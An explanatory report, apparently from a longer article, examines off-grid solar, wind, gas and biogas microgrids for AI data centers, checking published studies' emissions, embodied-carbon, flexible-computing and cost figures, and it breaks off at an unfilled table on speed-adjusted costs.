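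Air pollution permits can matter more than efficiency in the choice of generating technology. Oracle's Project Jupiter and a Nebius site in New Jersey switched to fuel cells because of permitting delays, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI infrastructure. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit far less smog-forming pollution than engines or turbines but still release CO2 when they run on natural gas.

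### Solar with gas backup in the American Southwest

The best-known proposal for combining solar and gas at AI data centers is a December 2024 report by Kyle Baranko and James McWalter of the software company Paces, Duncan Campbell of Scale Microgrids, and Zeke Hausfather and Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. They modeled thousands of off-grid systems of solar panels, batteries and gas generators, and summarized the results in *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, published by North American Clean Energy.

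The public cost calculator in the offgridai-us code repository (2024) starts with weather data for a chosen location. It estimates the solar output, simulates the flow of power between panels, battery, generator and data center, and calculates the levelized cost. In its sample case, a 100 MW data center has 250 MW of panels and a 125 MW generator. The generator can carry the whole load with capacity to spare, so a long cloudy spell raises emissions but doesn't stop the computers.

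A design with 44% solar costs nearly the same as gas alone and cuts emissions by more than a third. A design with 90% solar costs $23/MWh more than gas alone. Baranko and colleagues estimate that this equals around $50 per ton of CO2 avoided, and say large technology companies already pay similar prices for carbon offsets.

The $50 figure is plausible. Dividing $23 by $50 gives 0.46 tons avoided per megawatt-hour. If that is a 90% cut, the baseline is about 510 g/kWh, between the intensities of gas engines and simple turbines. The cost would be $57 per ton with engines as the baseline and $46 with simple turbines. If the developer would otherwise have built a combined-cycle plant, and the microgrid burned its remaining gas in engines, the same $23 would avoid fewer emissions, at about $69 per ton.

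The formula for operational emissions gives a 44% cut for the smaller design if the same generators supply both the microgrid and the all-gas baseline. The published figure of "more than a third" may be cautious wording. It would also fit a comparison with a more efficient gas plant, since a microgrid that gets 44% of its power from solar and the rest from engines emits 34% less than a combined-cycle plant. But that baseline doesn't fit the published $50 per ton, so the two results may rest on different assumptions.

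The cuts above are relative to gas power. Compared with a grid that emits 350 g/kWh, the 44% renewable design would cut emissions by 28% with gas engines or 12% with simple-cycle gas turbines. The 90% renewable design would cut them by 84% to 87% with either.

### Testing the 4.1 billion tons

Baranko and colleagues say the 90% design could prevent up to 4.1 billion tons of CO2 by 2030. At a saving of 0.46 tons per megawatt-hour, data centers would have to consume about 8,900 TWh to save that much.

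The IEA's figures make this impossible by 2030. If worldwide consumption rises steadily from 485 TWh in 2025 to 1,000 TWh in 2030, data centers will use about 4,000 TWh over the five years from 2026. If the 90% design powered all of them from the first day in place of gas, it would save 1.8 billion tons. Existing data centers already have a power supply, so a fairer limit counts only the growth since 2025. That growth adds up to about 1,500 TWh, which would save 0.7 billion tons, a sixth of the claim. The IEA's earlier projection of 945 TWh, quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Power Couple* (2026), would give slightly lower savings.

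The claim probably relies on the highest demand that Baranko and colleagues considered. They assumed that the large AI companies would need between 30 and 300 GW by 2030. At 300 GW, the 90% design would save 4.1 billion tons in about three and a half years. But 300 GW running all year would use 2,600 TWh, more than two and a half times what the IEA expects all the world's data centers to use.

The bottom of the range looks much more realistic. In *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) stand by an earlier forecast that U.S. AI power demand would grow from about 3 GW in 2023 to over 28 GW in 2026. Plans for on-site power are larger. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that developers plan to generate electricity on site for 59 data centers with a combined capacity of about 90 GW. If they built all 90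 GW with 90% solar and ran the sites at full power, saving 4.1 billion tons would take more than 11 years.

The number would make more sense as a lifetime saving, since about 50 GW of data centers with the 90% design would avoid that much over 20 years, but the published summary says "by 2030".

### Wind, solar and gas in five European cities

*Technoeconomic Feasibility of Wind and Solar Generation for Off-Grid Hyperscale Data Centres* (2025), a Loughborough University study in the journal *Energies*, models off-grid systems in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, Europe's main data center markets. Each system supplies a constant 50 MW for 35 years from wind, solar, batteries and gas engines. The engines can carry the whole load, so the sites need no diesel generators. Planning software used each location's weather data to search for the combination with the lowest lifetime cost.

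Wind supplied the most electricity at every site and gas the least. The Paris system relied least on gas, followed by Dublin, Amsterdam, the English site and Frankfurt. Emissions ranged from 21 to 74 g/kWh, including those from making the equipment.

If these emissions figures are per kilowatt-hour consumed, they imply that renewables supply at least about 84% of the electricity at the site with the highest emissions and 95% at the site with the lowest. The gas engines emit 450 g/kWh, so gas could supply at most about 16% and 5% of the electricity at those sites, even if burning it caused all the emissions. Compared with running on gas alone, emissions are also 84% to 95% lower.

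Emissions cuts compared with the grid vary more because the local grids differ. Gas alone would emit more than the grid in all five cities, but the grid is only 13% cleaner in Dublin and 21% cleaner in Frankfurt. A system at the top of the range still emits 79% less than Frankfurt's grid, which emits about 355 g/kWh. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants, which leaves much less room to cut emissions in Paris, even though the system there uses the least gas.

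The study's wind estimates may be too favorable. Its capacity factors for Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin are above the 30–35% that developers expect from new onshore wind farms in Europe, possibly because the simulated turbines are more than 150 meters tall. The researchers tested a 30% drop in wind output, with gas making up the difference. If wind had supplied 60% of the load, for example, gas would replace 18 percentage points of that, adding 81 g/kWh to emissions. With the 30% drop, emissions stayed below the grid's at every site except Paris.

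The comparison also uses each grid's 2023 average emissions for all 35 years, although the study acknowledges that grids will become cleaner. If emissions from Frankfurt's grid fell steadily from 355 g/kWh to zero over that period, they would average 178 g/kWh, and the microgrid would cut emissions by 58% instead of 79%.

Getting permits for wind and solar farms can take longer than building the data center, so the researchers suggest running on gas alone until the farms are ready. Three years on gas at full load, followed by 32 years at 74 g/kWh, would average 106 g/kWh. For a site that would otherwise emit 21 g/kWh, the same three years would raise the average to about 58 g/kWh, nearly three times as much. Data centers often fill up gradually, which would make the increase smaller.

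### Backup without fossil gas

A different fuel can lower emissions without increasing renewable coverage. TaiyangNews' *LUT Study* describes a 1,000 MW off-grid supply that researchers at LUT University in Finland designed for Nordic conditions, with wind, solar, batteries and a power plant that burns biogas. Biogas comes from decaying plants, food waste or manure. Burning it returns carbon that plants recently took from the air, so emissions accounts usually count its CO2 as zero. Methane leaks can cancel part of that benefit.

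The LUT design still needs the biogas plant, even though its wind and solar capacity is about seven times the data center's demand. According to pv magazine (2026), backup was crucial both for continuous power and for a lower target of 8,000 full-load hours a year, or 91% of the maximum. If biogas supplied 5% of the electricity at a 100 MW data center, engines with 40% efficiency would burn about 110,000 MWh of biogas a year.

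Thermal batteries could also supply the remaining hours. They use surplus electricity to heat bricks or similar material, and a steam turbine can later turn the heat back into electricity. *Could Hot Bricks Make Data Centers Cleaner?* (Gearino, 2026) describes them as a way to reduce data centers' dependence on natural gas. Energy Innovation's *Clean Energy Parks With Thermal Infrastructure* proposes using them with renewables to avoid gas altogether. At a conversion efficiency of 40%, delivering 1,000 MWh would take 2,500 MWh of surplus electricity, about what an oversized solar farm discards on one sunny day.

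### Slowing, pausing and moving the work

Operators can reduce a data center's power use most quickly by *power capping*, which limits how much power each chip can draw. The chip lowers its speed and voltage, so the job continues more slowly. Operators can also give a job fewer chips or pause it completely.

Pausing depends on *checkpointing*, in which a training program regularly saves the model's state to storage, including the numbers it has learned so far. After a pause, the program loads the last checkpoint and continues. If it saves a new checkpoint just before stopping, it loses almost no work. Since a training run can last weeks, an occasional save and restart adds little time.

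In a microgrid, deferring one kilowatt-hour of computing from a night on gas engines to a noon with surplus solar avoids the full 450 grams the engines would have emitted. But the site needs spare chips at noon to catch up, or the job finishes later.

Inference can't be deferred for long when users are waiting, but operators can route the requests to another data center. This saves only the difference between the emissions avoided at the first site and those the extra demand causes at the second. If the first site runs on gas at 550 g/kWh and extra demand on the second site's grid causes 650 g/kWh, rerouting adds 100 grams per kilowatt-hour. A calculation using that grid's average intensity of, say, 350 g/kWh would wrongly show a saving of 200 grams.

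The TU Delft thesis *Powering Flexible Data Centers with Off-Grid Renewable Hybrid Power Plants* pairs off-grid wind, solar and batteries with four types of computing: firm, flexible within a day, flexible within a week, and opportunistic. Postponing work for up to a day can help the site through a windless night, but in a five-day cloudy spell the site needs work that can wait a week. Opportunistic jobs could use electricity that the site would otherwise discard.

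### Field trials

Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, tested these methods on 256 Nvidia chips in a commercial data center in Phoenix, Arizona. On two days in May 2025, when local electricity demand was near its peak, software reduced the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours. It lowered and restored power over 15 minutes and avoided a surge afterwards.

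The software sorted jobs into four tiers. The strictest allowed no slowdown, while the others allowed jobs to lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their average speed over three to six hours. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its limit. Moderate power caps slowed the chips only modestly, but tighter caps slowed them much more. Under mid-range caps, pre-training, the first stage of training, slowed more than fine-tuning or inference.

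Williams and colleagues ran a five-day trial in London on 96 newer Nvidia chips that drew 130 kW. They didn't give the software the job schedule in advance, and some requests came without warning. In one test based on a 2019 lightning strike, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests, it held reductions of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours, while high-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed.

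In another experiment, the cluster followed a carbon intensity signal that changed every five minutes, using less power when the grid was dirtier. Williams and colleagues don't report the total CO2 saved. If the cluster did the postponed work later, the saving would depend on how much the grid's carbon intensity differed between the two times.

They also tested rerouting requests between two 60 kW clusters, one in Virginia near Washington, D.C., and one in Chicago. When they limited power at the Virginia site for three hours, about 10% of its live requests moved to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. Users of the Virginia site waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. Both sites are on the PJM grid, so the trial is better evidence that rerouting can relieve a local power shortage than that it can shift computing to cleaner power.

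These trials are good evidence that AI clusters can respond quickly and precisely to requests. Most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which makes the software, but utilities and other partners set the requests. A larger uncertainty is whether a 100 MW site could do the same, since the London cluster drew less than a seven-hundredth of that power. Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia have formed an alliance to promote flexible AI data centers, according to *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (2026).

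The reductions would fill only a small part of a microgrid's shortfall. A 25% cut for three hours would save 75 MWh at a 100 MW site, about 5% of what a solar microgrid needs on a 14-hour night. Even a 40% cut for ten hours would save only 400 MWh.

### Scheduling computers and batteries together

*Carbon-Aware Compute—Power Scheduling for AI Data Centers with Microgrid Prosumer Operations* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulated one day at three data centers with their own generation and batteries, using only synthetic data. The software decided when to charge each battery, when to trade electricity with the grid, and where to send inference requests. Training jobs could not pause or move once they had started.

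The study reports emissions without naming a unit. They were 707 when the software planned computing and energy together, 1,978 when it optimized only the computing, and 1,918 when it optimized only the energy supply. With joint planning, emissions were 843 without a battery and 2,795 without rerouting inference, so in this example rerouting cut emissions far more than storage did.

The study maximized operating profit under a cap on emissions. Removing the cap left emissions at 706, so the low figure was a by-product of profitable scheduling. The comparison may also be flawed, because the published equations neither reward nor require training, and the software could have saved energy by leaving training jobs out. Without results for how much training each schedule completed, the 63–64% reductions from joint planning are weak evidence for what a real data center could achieve.

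Ownership affects whether anyone uses such a schedule. Google can shift work across its own data centers and keep the benefit, and *From Grid to Chip* (2026) notes that Google has demonstrated carbon-aware computing across its fleet. In a colocation data center, the operator buys the power and rents space to other companies. It can't pause its tenants' jobs on its own, so it would have to offer them a discount or another reason to agree.

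### The cost of idle chips

The main objection to pausing computing is that AI chips are too expensive to leave idle. At the rental price of $2.40 per chip-hour that Newkirk and colleagues use, pausing enough computing to save one kilowatt-hour costs about $2.40. If a gas engine would have supplied that electricity, the pause avoids 450 grams of CO2, which works out to more than $5,000 per ton. Baranko and colleagues' 90% solar design costs around $50 per ton. Capping the chips' power is cheaper than pausing them if their speed falls by a smaller percentage than their power. If a 25% cut in power slowed the work by only 10%, the cost would be about $2,100 per ton.

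Advocates of flexible computing reply that cutting power for a few hours a year may be enough. Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that up to 100 GW of new data centers could connect to the U.S. grid without extensive new power plants or lines if they cut their power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. That is 2.3% of the year, not "far less than 1%" as they describe it, but the data centers would use only 0.6% less electricity over the year, so the loss of computing would still be small. The Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026) reports that modest reductions at peak hours could greatly reduce the need for new generating capacity.

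The reply is convincing for grid connections, but 200 such hours do little to reduce the data center's own emissions. At a 100 MW site, they save 5,000 MWh, which avoids 2,250 tons of CO2 if the power would otherwise have come from gas engines. That is less than 1% of what the site would emit in a year on a 350 g/kWh grid without a microgrid.

At an islanded site without a generator, pausing some computing can replace batteries that would otherwise mostly sit unused. Cutting power use by 25% throughout the five-day cloudy spell would save 3,000 MWh, more than a third of the shortfall. Lithium batteries to store that much energy would cost about $840 million at Newkirk and colleagues' prices. The lost computing would cost at most about $7 million each time, even if the chips slowed by as much as their power fell. Gas engines could supply the same energy for much less than the lost computing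 would cost, but they would emit about 1,350 tons of CO2.

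## Emissions from making the equipment and effects on the wider grid

Most of a microgrid's embodied emissions, from making, transporting and installing the equipment, occur before it delivers any power. Irion and colleagues count 630 kg of CO2 per kilowatt of solar panels, 1,046 metric tons per 3 MW wind turbine, and 62 kg per kilowatt-hour of battery capacity. At those rates, the 360 MW of panels and the 1,400 MWh battery in the sunny-day example would cause about 314,000 metric tons of emissions, slightly more than the 100 MW data center would cause in a year on a grid that emits 350 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

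Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, companies should report all the emissions from making their equipment in the year they buy it. These emissions fall under Scope 3, which covers indirect emissions other than those from purchased energy. A company that builds a large microgrid may therefore report a jump in emissions first and the savings later.

### How well the factors are known

Irion and colleagues' solar emissions factor is for "low carbon" modules. It leaves out the mounting frames, cables and inverters, so it is probably too low for a whole solar farm.

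In a newer paper, *Grid-Interactive Operation of Solar-Integrated Data Centers*, Yang and colleagues assign 1,650 tons of emissions a year to 50 MW of panels and 233 tons a year to the battery. Over 25 years, the panels' emissions total 825 kg per kilowatt, 31% more than Irion and colleagues assume. If the battery holds 50 MWh and lasts 13 years, its emissions total 61 kg per kilowatt-hour of capacity, almost the same as Irion and colleagues' figure.

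*Carbon Explorer* (2022), an older study of 13 Meta data center locations, uses much higher figures of 40–70 grams per kilowatt-hour generated for solar, 10–15 grams for wind, and 74–134 kg per kilowatt-hour of battery capacity. With a capacity factor of 25% and a 25-year life, Irion and colleagues' solar factor works out to about 12 g/kWh, and Yang and colleagues' to 15. Wiesner and Kao cite a life-cycle figure of 48 g/kWh, which is within *Carbon Explorer*'s range for solar. The gap may be partly due to cleaner factories and partly to a narrower definition of the equipment.

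### Payback for each enlargement

Carbon payback time is how long equipment has to run before the operational emissions it avoids equal its embodied emissions:

*payback time = added embodied emissions ÷ operational emissions avoided per year*

The table applies this to Irion and colleagues' Houston designs. Each row compares a design with the next smaller one, as if the developer were choosing between them before construction. The last column assumes a cleaner Texas grid. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) uses a projection in which the grid's carbon intensity falls by 41.6% by 2030.

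| Larger design | Coverage | Added embodied emissions (tons) | Operational emissions avoided (tons a day) | Payback (years) | Payback on a 41.6% cleaner grid (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 MW wind, 7.5 MWh battery | 71% | 4,649 | 9.66 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 9 MW wind, 8 MW solar, 22.5 MWh | 92% | 4,924 | 3.98 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 12 MW wind, 12 MW solar, 52.5 MWh | 99% | 5,426 | 1.66 | 9.0 | 15 |
| 30 MW wind, 40 MW solar, 60 MWh | 100% | 24,381 | 0.22 | about 300 | about 520 |

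The largest system as a whole takes seven years to avoid as many emissions as making it caused, but almost all of that reduction comes from equipment that the next smaller design also has. Over their working lives, the additional 46 MW of wind and solar and 7.5 MWh of storage would avoid fewer emissions than making them caused.

In Berkeley, the same calculation gives 2.9, 4.1, 8.9 and roughly 1,200 years. The first enlargement takes more than twice as long as in Houston, partly because California's grid is cleaner.

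Extra panels for rare bad weather also perform poorly on this measure. The 100 MW data center needed another 910 MW of panels to get through five cloudy days without a larger battery. Making them would emit about 573,000 tons. Gas engines covering the same shortfall would emit about 3,800 tons per spell, so even with three such spells a year, the panels would take 50 years to offset the emissions from making them. The panels would also save some gas on moderately dull days, which would shorten that time, but burning a small amount of backup gas can still emit less than making the extra panels.

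### Totals over 20 years

Irion and colleagues also project each design's emissions over 20 years, assuming constant daily emissions and no equipment replacement. The table's totals come from their figures. The last column is based on one battery replacement and a grid whose carbon intensity falls steadily to zero over the 20 years.

| Site and coverage | Embodied (tons) | Operational, 20 years (tons) | Total (tons) | Cut in operational emissions | Cut in total | Cut in total with a new battery and a grid falling to zero |
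|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, grid only | 0 | 113,400 | 113,400 | – | – | – |
| Houston, 71% | 4,600 | 42,900 | 47,600 | 62% | 58% | 53% |
| Houston, 92% | 9,600 | 13,900 | 23,400 | 88% | 79% | 68% |
| Houston, 99% | 15,000 | 1,800 | 16,800 | 98% | 85% | 66% |
| Houston, 100% | 39,400 | 100 | 39,500 | 99.9% | 65% | 24% |
| Berkeley, grid only | 0 | 68,100 | 68,100 | – | – | – |
| Berkeley, 60% | 5,000 | 33,900 | 38,900 | 50% | 43% | 31% |
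| Berkeley, 92% | 9,900 | 9,700 | 19,600 | 86% | 71% | 50% |
| Berkeley, 99.6% | 14,000 | 600 | 14,500 | 99% | 79% | 49% |
| Berkeley, 99.95% | 39,400 | 100 | 39,500 | 99.8% | 42% | −27% |

At first, the grid-only case has the lowest total emissions because it needs no new equipment. It overtakes the largest microgrid to become the highest of the five after about 7 years in Houston and 12 in Berkeley. After 20 years, the largest microgrid still has the third-highest total in Houston and the second-highest in Berkeley. The designs with about 99% coverage have the lowest totals.

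Those totals depend heavily on the emissions assumed for making solar panels. If these were three times what Irion and colleagues assume, which would still be slightly below the bottom of the range in *Carbon Explorer*, Berkeley's all-solar design with 92% coverage would cut emissions by 49% instead of 71%. The Houston design without solar would still cut them by 58%.

*Carbon Explorer* described the same trade-off earlier, for wind and solar farms on the regional grid rather than on site. Its software searches for the combination of farms, batteries and spare servers with the lowest total of operational and embodied emissions. For one Oregon data center without storage, raising coverage from 95% to 99.9% took more than five times as much wind and solar investment as reaching 95%. With batteries, the lowest-carbon design reached full coverage at four of the 13 locations and 82–99% at the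 others.

Flexible computing also has embodied emissions, because running postponed jobs when wind and sun are plentiful requires extra servers. In *Carbon Explorer*, data centers needed 6–76% more server capacity in the lowest-carbon designs without batteries.

### Battery replacement and a cleaner grid

Solar panels and wind turbines often last more than 20 years, but batteries may need replacing after 10 to 15. A new battery for the Houston design with 99% coverage would add 3,255 tons, raising the design's 20-year total emissions by about a fifth. The design would still have the lowest total if the grid stayed as carbon-intensive as it is now.

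Counting the whole replacement against the data center may be too harsh. The batteries that Newkirk and colleagues replace still have 89% of their original capacity on average and could be used elsewhere. The owner could also keep the old modules and add enough new ones to make up for the lost capacity.

A cleaner grid also lowers the savings. If the grid's carbon intensity falls steadily to zero and the battery needs replacing, the designs with 92% coverage emit slightly less in total than those with 99%. Under these assumptions, no design in Berkeley cuts total emissions by more than about half, and the largest emits 27% more than buying all the power from the grid would.

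An islanded solar site that would otherwise burn gas has a much larger margin. Newkirk and colleagues' southern California candidate, scaled to an average load of 100 MW, has about 890 MW of panels and 2,100 MWh of storage. With Irion and colleagues' emission factors, the equipment and one replacement battery would account for about 38 g/kWh over 25 years, or about 90 g/kWh if the solar factor were tripled. Both figures are far below the 450 to 550 g/kWh emitted by gas engines and simple-cycle turbines.

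### Would the panels do more good elsewhere?

Lower total emissions at the site don't guarantee an equal cut in global emissions. The global effect depends on what would have happened to the equipment, the grid and the computing without the microgrid.

On-site panels may displace little fossil power if the local grid already has a lot of solar. In Yang and colleagues' simulation of a California data center with a 100 MW peak load, 50 MW of panels cut yearly emissions, including embodied emissions, by roughly 10–15%. The panels mainly replaced midday grid power that was already fairly clean, so the average carbon intensity of the power the site still bought rose by over 10%.

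*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* reports that the average carbon intensity of California's grid fell to roughly 60 g/kWh around midday in early March 2026. In regions that rely mainly on gas, the marginal intensity is typically 400–600 g/kWh. The same solar panels could therefore avoid several times as much CO2 per kilowatt-hour in those regions as in California, at least at first.

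On-site generation can also have an advantage over a distant solar farm when power lines are congested. *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025) illustrates this with an invented grid that emits 0.6 tons per megawatt-hour on average. Adding a 5 MW load behind a congested line raises the grid's emissions from 27 to 36 tons an hour, or 1.8 tons for each additional megawatt-hour. New capacity on the other side of the bottleneck doesn't prevent this increase, but solar panels beside the load could while the sun is shining.

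In the long run, sending panels to the most carbon-intensive grid may cut emissions less than the marginal figures suggest. *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy* (Riepin and Brown, 2024) cites a modeling study by Xu and colleagues that found "zero or near-zero long-run impact" from buying clean power on this basis. The purchases displaced almost only other carbon-free plants rather than fossil ones.

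This is a problem of additionality, or whether a project adds clean generation that nobody would otherwise have built. On-site panels are usually new, unlike an old wind farm that sells certificates, but they aren't necessarily additional, because the microgrid may take the customer of a solar farm that would otherwise have gone ahead. A data center can also make a project possible by promising to buy its power for many years. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* gives the example of a 190 MW solar farm with a 50 MW battery in New Mexico, which regulators and utilities considered viable partly because of Meta's commitment.

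### A grid the site cannot reach

The comparison with panels on the public grid assumes that a grid connection is available, but for the first few years it may not be. Newkirk and colleagues assume that an islanded solar site takes two years to build and that a grid connection can take four or five. They estimate the wait from records of new power plants because they lack equally good data on large customers, so the estimate applies more directly to a solar farm than to a data center.

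Meanwhile, developers are mostly building gas generation. Xie and colleagues compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centers, identified those oriented towards AI, and added up their documented expansion plans. They project that on-site generation will supply 20% of the electricity for U.S. AI data centers in 2030. Simple gas turbines provide 83% of that supply. None of the remaining categories is solar, although the inventory records only the main source at each site.

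Xie and colleagues project that a cleaner grid would reduce the 2030 emissions of AI data centers in Texas from about 17 million tons to 10 million, but that on-site gas generation would raise them back to 16 million. Replacing one of those gas plants with a solar microgrid would therefore cut emissions meaningfully, even if the same panels might have cut them more on an accessible grid. The projection depends on announced plans, and some of the sites may never open or may connect to the grid sooner. Xie and colleagues recommend that the sites switch to grid power once it becomes available and keep their generators for backup.

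Connecting a data center to the grid may also lead the utility to build a gas plant. *Impact of Data Center Load on Co-Optimized Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning* (2026) adds 500 MW of data centers to a standard test grid, and the cheapest expansion plan then includes a new 400 MW combined-cycle gas plant. The utility Entergy Louisiana has proposed more than 2,000 MW of new gas capacity in connection with a 2,000 MW Meta campus, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*. A solar microgrid could avoid the need for such a plant, but only if it doesn't depend on the utility for full backup.

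### Exported and discarded surplus

Irion and colleagues count no emissions savings from exported electricity, which largely explains why the last enlargement of their Houston microgrid would take 300 years to offset the emissions from making the additional equipment. At capacity factors of 25% for solar and 35% for wind, the larger system would produce about 116,000 MWh more each year. If the site exported all of it and each kilowatt-hour displaced 400 grams of CO2, offsetting those emissions would take about six months. Even at 100 grams, it would take about two years. The 300-year figure still applies if the site discards the surplus.

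The value of exports is probably between those extremes, because a site has the most surplus when nearby solar and wind farms are also producing a lot. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) notes that the results of on-site solar and wind depend on export limits and on how much power the local lines can accept. A site that built a microgrid because it couldn't get a grid connection can't export power.

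Riepin and Brown modeled how clean power purchases affect the whole European electricity system. In their main scenario, set in Ireland in 2025, buyers with 10% of corporate and industrial demand, a steady 220 MW, commit to clean power. To match their demand with carbon-free electricity in every hour, they need up to 4,000 MW of new local wind and solar, plus batteries. Ireland's power sector emissions fall by 0.6 million tons a year, or 14%.

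That is more than the 0.34 million tons the buyers would cause without the commitment, by using about 1.93 TWh of grid electricity at 177 g/kWh. Exports of surplus power, which the model limits to 20% of the buyers' yearly demand, explain part of the difference. The buyers also stop drawing on the grid in hours with little wind or sun, when it burns more gas than average. By Irion and colleagues' emission factors, making 4,000 MW of wind and solar equipment would emit 1.4 to 2.5 million tons. The system would take about two to four years to offset this, not counting emissions from making the batteries.

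Riepin and Brown reran the model with no exports to separate the two effects. Better alignment between supply and demand still accounted for a major share of the cut in every region and year they studied. This case is the closest to an islanded microgrid, though the model's buyers are still connected to the grid and their wind and solar farms can be anywhere in the region.

The benefit depends on the grid. Each megawatt-hour of demand matched in this way avoids 572 kg of CO2 in Poland in 2025 but less than 4 kg in Denmark in 2030. Riepin and Brown limited exports because unlimited sales could displace other renewable plants and make the purchases less additional. Google, a leading supporter of hourly matching, funded Riepin's work. The model's code is public, so other researchers can check the results.

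Shi and Yan describe emissions accounting for a campus that both generates and consumes electricity as unsettled. A company could report the same emissions cut at its site whether it exported its surplus electricity or discarded it, although the effects on the grid would differ greatly.

### Computing that would not otherwise have run

A microgrid that starts sooner than a grid connection may also add computing. Suppose the 100 MW data center would otherwise have waited three years to connect to a 350 g/kWh grid. Over the 20 years after the microgrid opens, the grid-connected data center would run for 17 years and emit 5.2 million tons. A microgrid with 44% coverage and simple gas turbines would run for all 20 years and emit 5.4 million tons. That is about 4% more than the grid-connected data center, whereas a year-by-year comparison shows the microgrid emitting 12% less. At 90% coverage,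 the early start would only reduce the cut from 84% to 82%. These figures leave out embodied emissions.

Whether the extra three years add to the world's computing depends on what would otherwise happen to the chips during that time. Newkirk and colleagues treat the computing forgone during the wait as a loss caused by slow construction, which implies that faster power adds computing. If the owner would have installed the same chips in another data center, the microgrid only changes where the work runs, and it avoids whatever emissions the work would have caused at the other site. The microgrid is more likely to add computing where a shortage of power, rather than of chips, is holding back construction.

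Total demand can matter as much as the source of power. *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (2025) models the PJM grid under several assumptions about AI. In 2040, yearly operational emissions reach 203.6 million tons with high demand, compared with about 109 million if the AI boom collapses. Demand is an input to the model, so the study doesn't estimate how much computing would be added if power were available sooner. Xie and colleagues also fix demand in advance, and they project that emissions from the world's AI data centers in 2030 will be 2.4 times the 2024 level even if power grids follow a path to net zero by 2050.

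## Cost, construction time and land

A solar microgrid costs more to build than a gas plant but less to run, because the gas plant needs fuel every year. Levelized cost makes the two comparable by dividing each system's lifetime cost by the electricity it delivers, with both discounted to present value.

In a present value, later amounts count for less. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a dollar spent ten years from now counts as 51 cents. Discounting the kilowatt-hours the same way makes the levelized cost equal to the constant price that would repay every cost with interest.

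Newkirk and colleagues assume that one kilowatt of solar panels in an alternating-current system costs about $1,064 to buy and install and $17 a year to maintain. At a capacity factor of 28.4%, it produces 2,488 kWh a year. Over 25 years at a 7% discount rate, and ignoring wear, the levelized cost of that electricity is $43/MWh. It would be $31/MWh at a 3% rate and $61/MWh at 12%. Solar power is therefore cheap when used as it is generated, and most of a solar microgrid's cost comes from supplying power at night and during weeks with little sun.

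### Two estimates for West Texas

S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) compares two ways to power a 627 MW data center in West Texas from 2028 without the grid. Costs are in 2028 dollars and leave out tax credits.

| | Combined-cycle gas plant | Solar and batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 627 MW plant | 2,705 MW of panels, 903 MW ten-hour battery |
| Capital cost per kilowatt | $2,293 | $1,118 for panels, $2,103 for the battery |
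| Cost over 20 years | $2.9 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Levelized cost | $61/MWh | $130/MWh |

S&P Global puts the extra cost of solar at $3.5 billion, but its totals differ by $3.3 billion. If the plants run at full output, the totals match the levelized costs at a discount rate of just under 10%. A rate that high disadvantages solar, because most of its costs come at the start.

Newkirk and colleagues also modeled a West Texas site with 100,000 chips. Their solar and battery systems cost far more, at $330/MWh with AC distribution and $270/MWh with direct current (DC). These figures are in 2022 dollars, so adjusting for inflation would widen the gap.

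Most of the gap comes from system size. For each 100 MW of load, S&P Global's design has about 430 MW of panels and 1,440 MWh of storage, not much more than the sunny-day example needed. S&P Global sized it on average values and acknowledges that it won't fully power the data center through several cloudy days, or when snow stays on the panels. Newkirk and colleagues require full power in 99% of hours, which takes about 890 MW of panels and 2,100 MWh of storage even in southern California.

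Equipment prices explain little of the cost difference between the two designs. S&P Global's design would cost about $790 million per 100 MW of load at either its own prices or Newkirk and colleagues' DC prices. The larger California design would cost about $1.4 billion for the same load.

S&P Global's solar estimate is too high because it assumes all the solar power passes through a battery that loses 20% of the energy. The computers could use daytime output directly. If they took 42% of their electricity straight from the panels and the rest through a battery that returned 90% of the energy stored in it, the site would need about 15% fewer panels, saving roughly $450 million.

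The gas plant in the comparison also falls short of 99% uptime. S&P Global expects unplanned outages 2% of the time and maintenance another 7%, which adds up to 788 hours a year. Newkirk and colleagues add diesel generators that can carry the full load. They estimate that gas power costs $104/MWh for a site with 500,000 chips, about the same size as S&P Global's, with fuel prices close to those in Texas.

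On energy cost alone, gas is still cheaper than solar at large sites in most of the country. Gas plants get cheaper per kilowatt-hour as they get bigger, while the cost of solar and batteries hardly changes with size. In eastern Colorado, gas and DC solar cost the same at about 30 MW, and gas is cheaper above that. Grid power is generally cheaper than both. The two studies reach opposite conclusions because Newkirk and colleagues also include the cost of waiting.

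### The cost of waiting

Newkirk and colleagues value the computing lost before a site opens at the market rental price of its chips:

*lost computing = number of chips × hours of waiting × rental price per chip-hour*

They add this to the other costs:

*speed-adjusted cost = present value of (energy costs + lost computing) ÷ present value of electricity delivered*

At $2.40 per chip per hour, the use of 100,000 chips is worth $2.1 billion a year, or $175 million a month. Powering them for a year with West Texas solar at $0.27/kWh costs about $237 million. A one-month delay therefore costs as much as nearly nine months of electricity.

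The table applies the formula to a 100 MW load with 100,000 chips, using a 7% discount rate over the 27 years after the decision to build. The levelized costs, grid price and waiting times come from Newkirk and colleagues, and the other columns follow from them.

| Supply | Levelized cost ($/kWh) | Opens after (years) | Discounted electricity (billion kWh) | Energy cost ($ billion) | Lost computing ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Speed-adjusted cost ($/kWh) |
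|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
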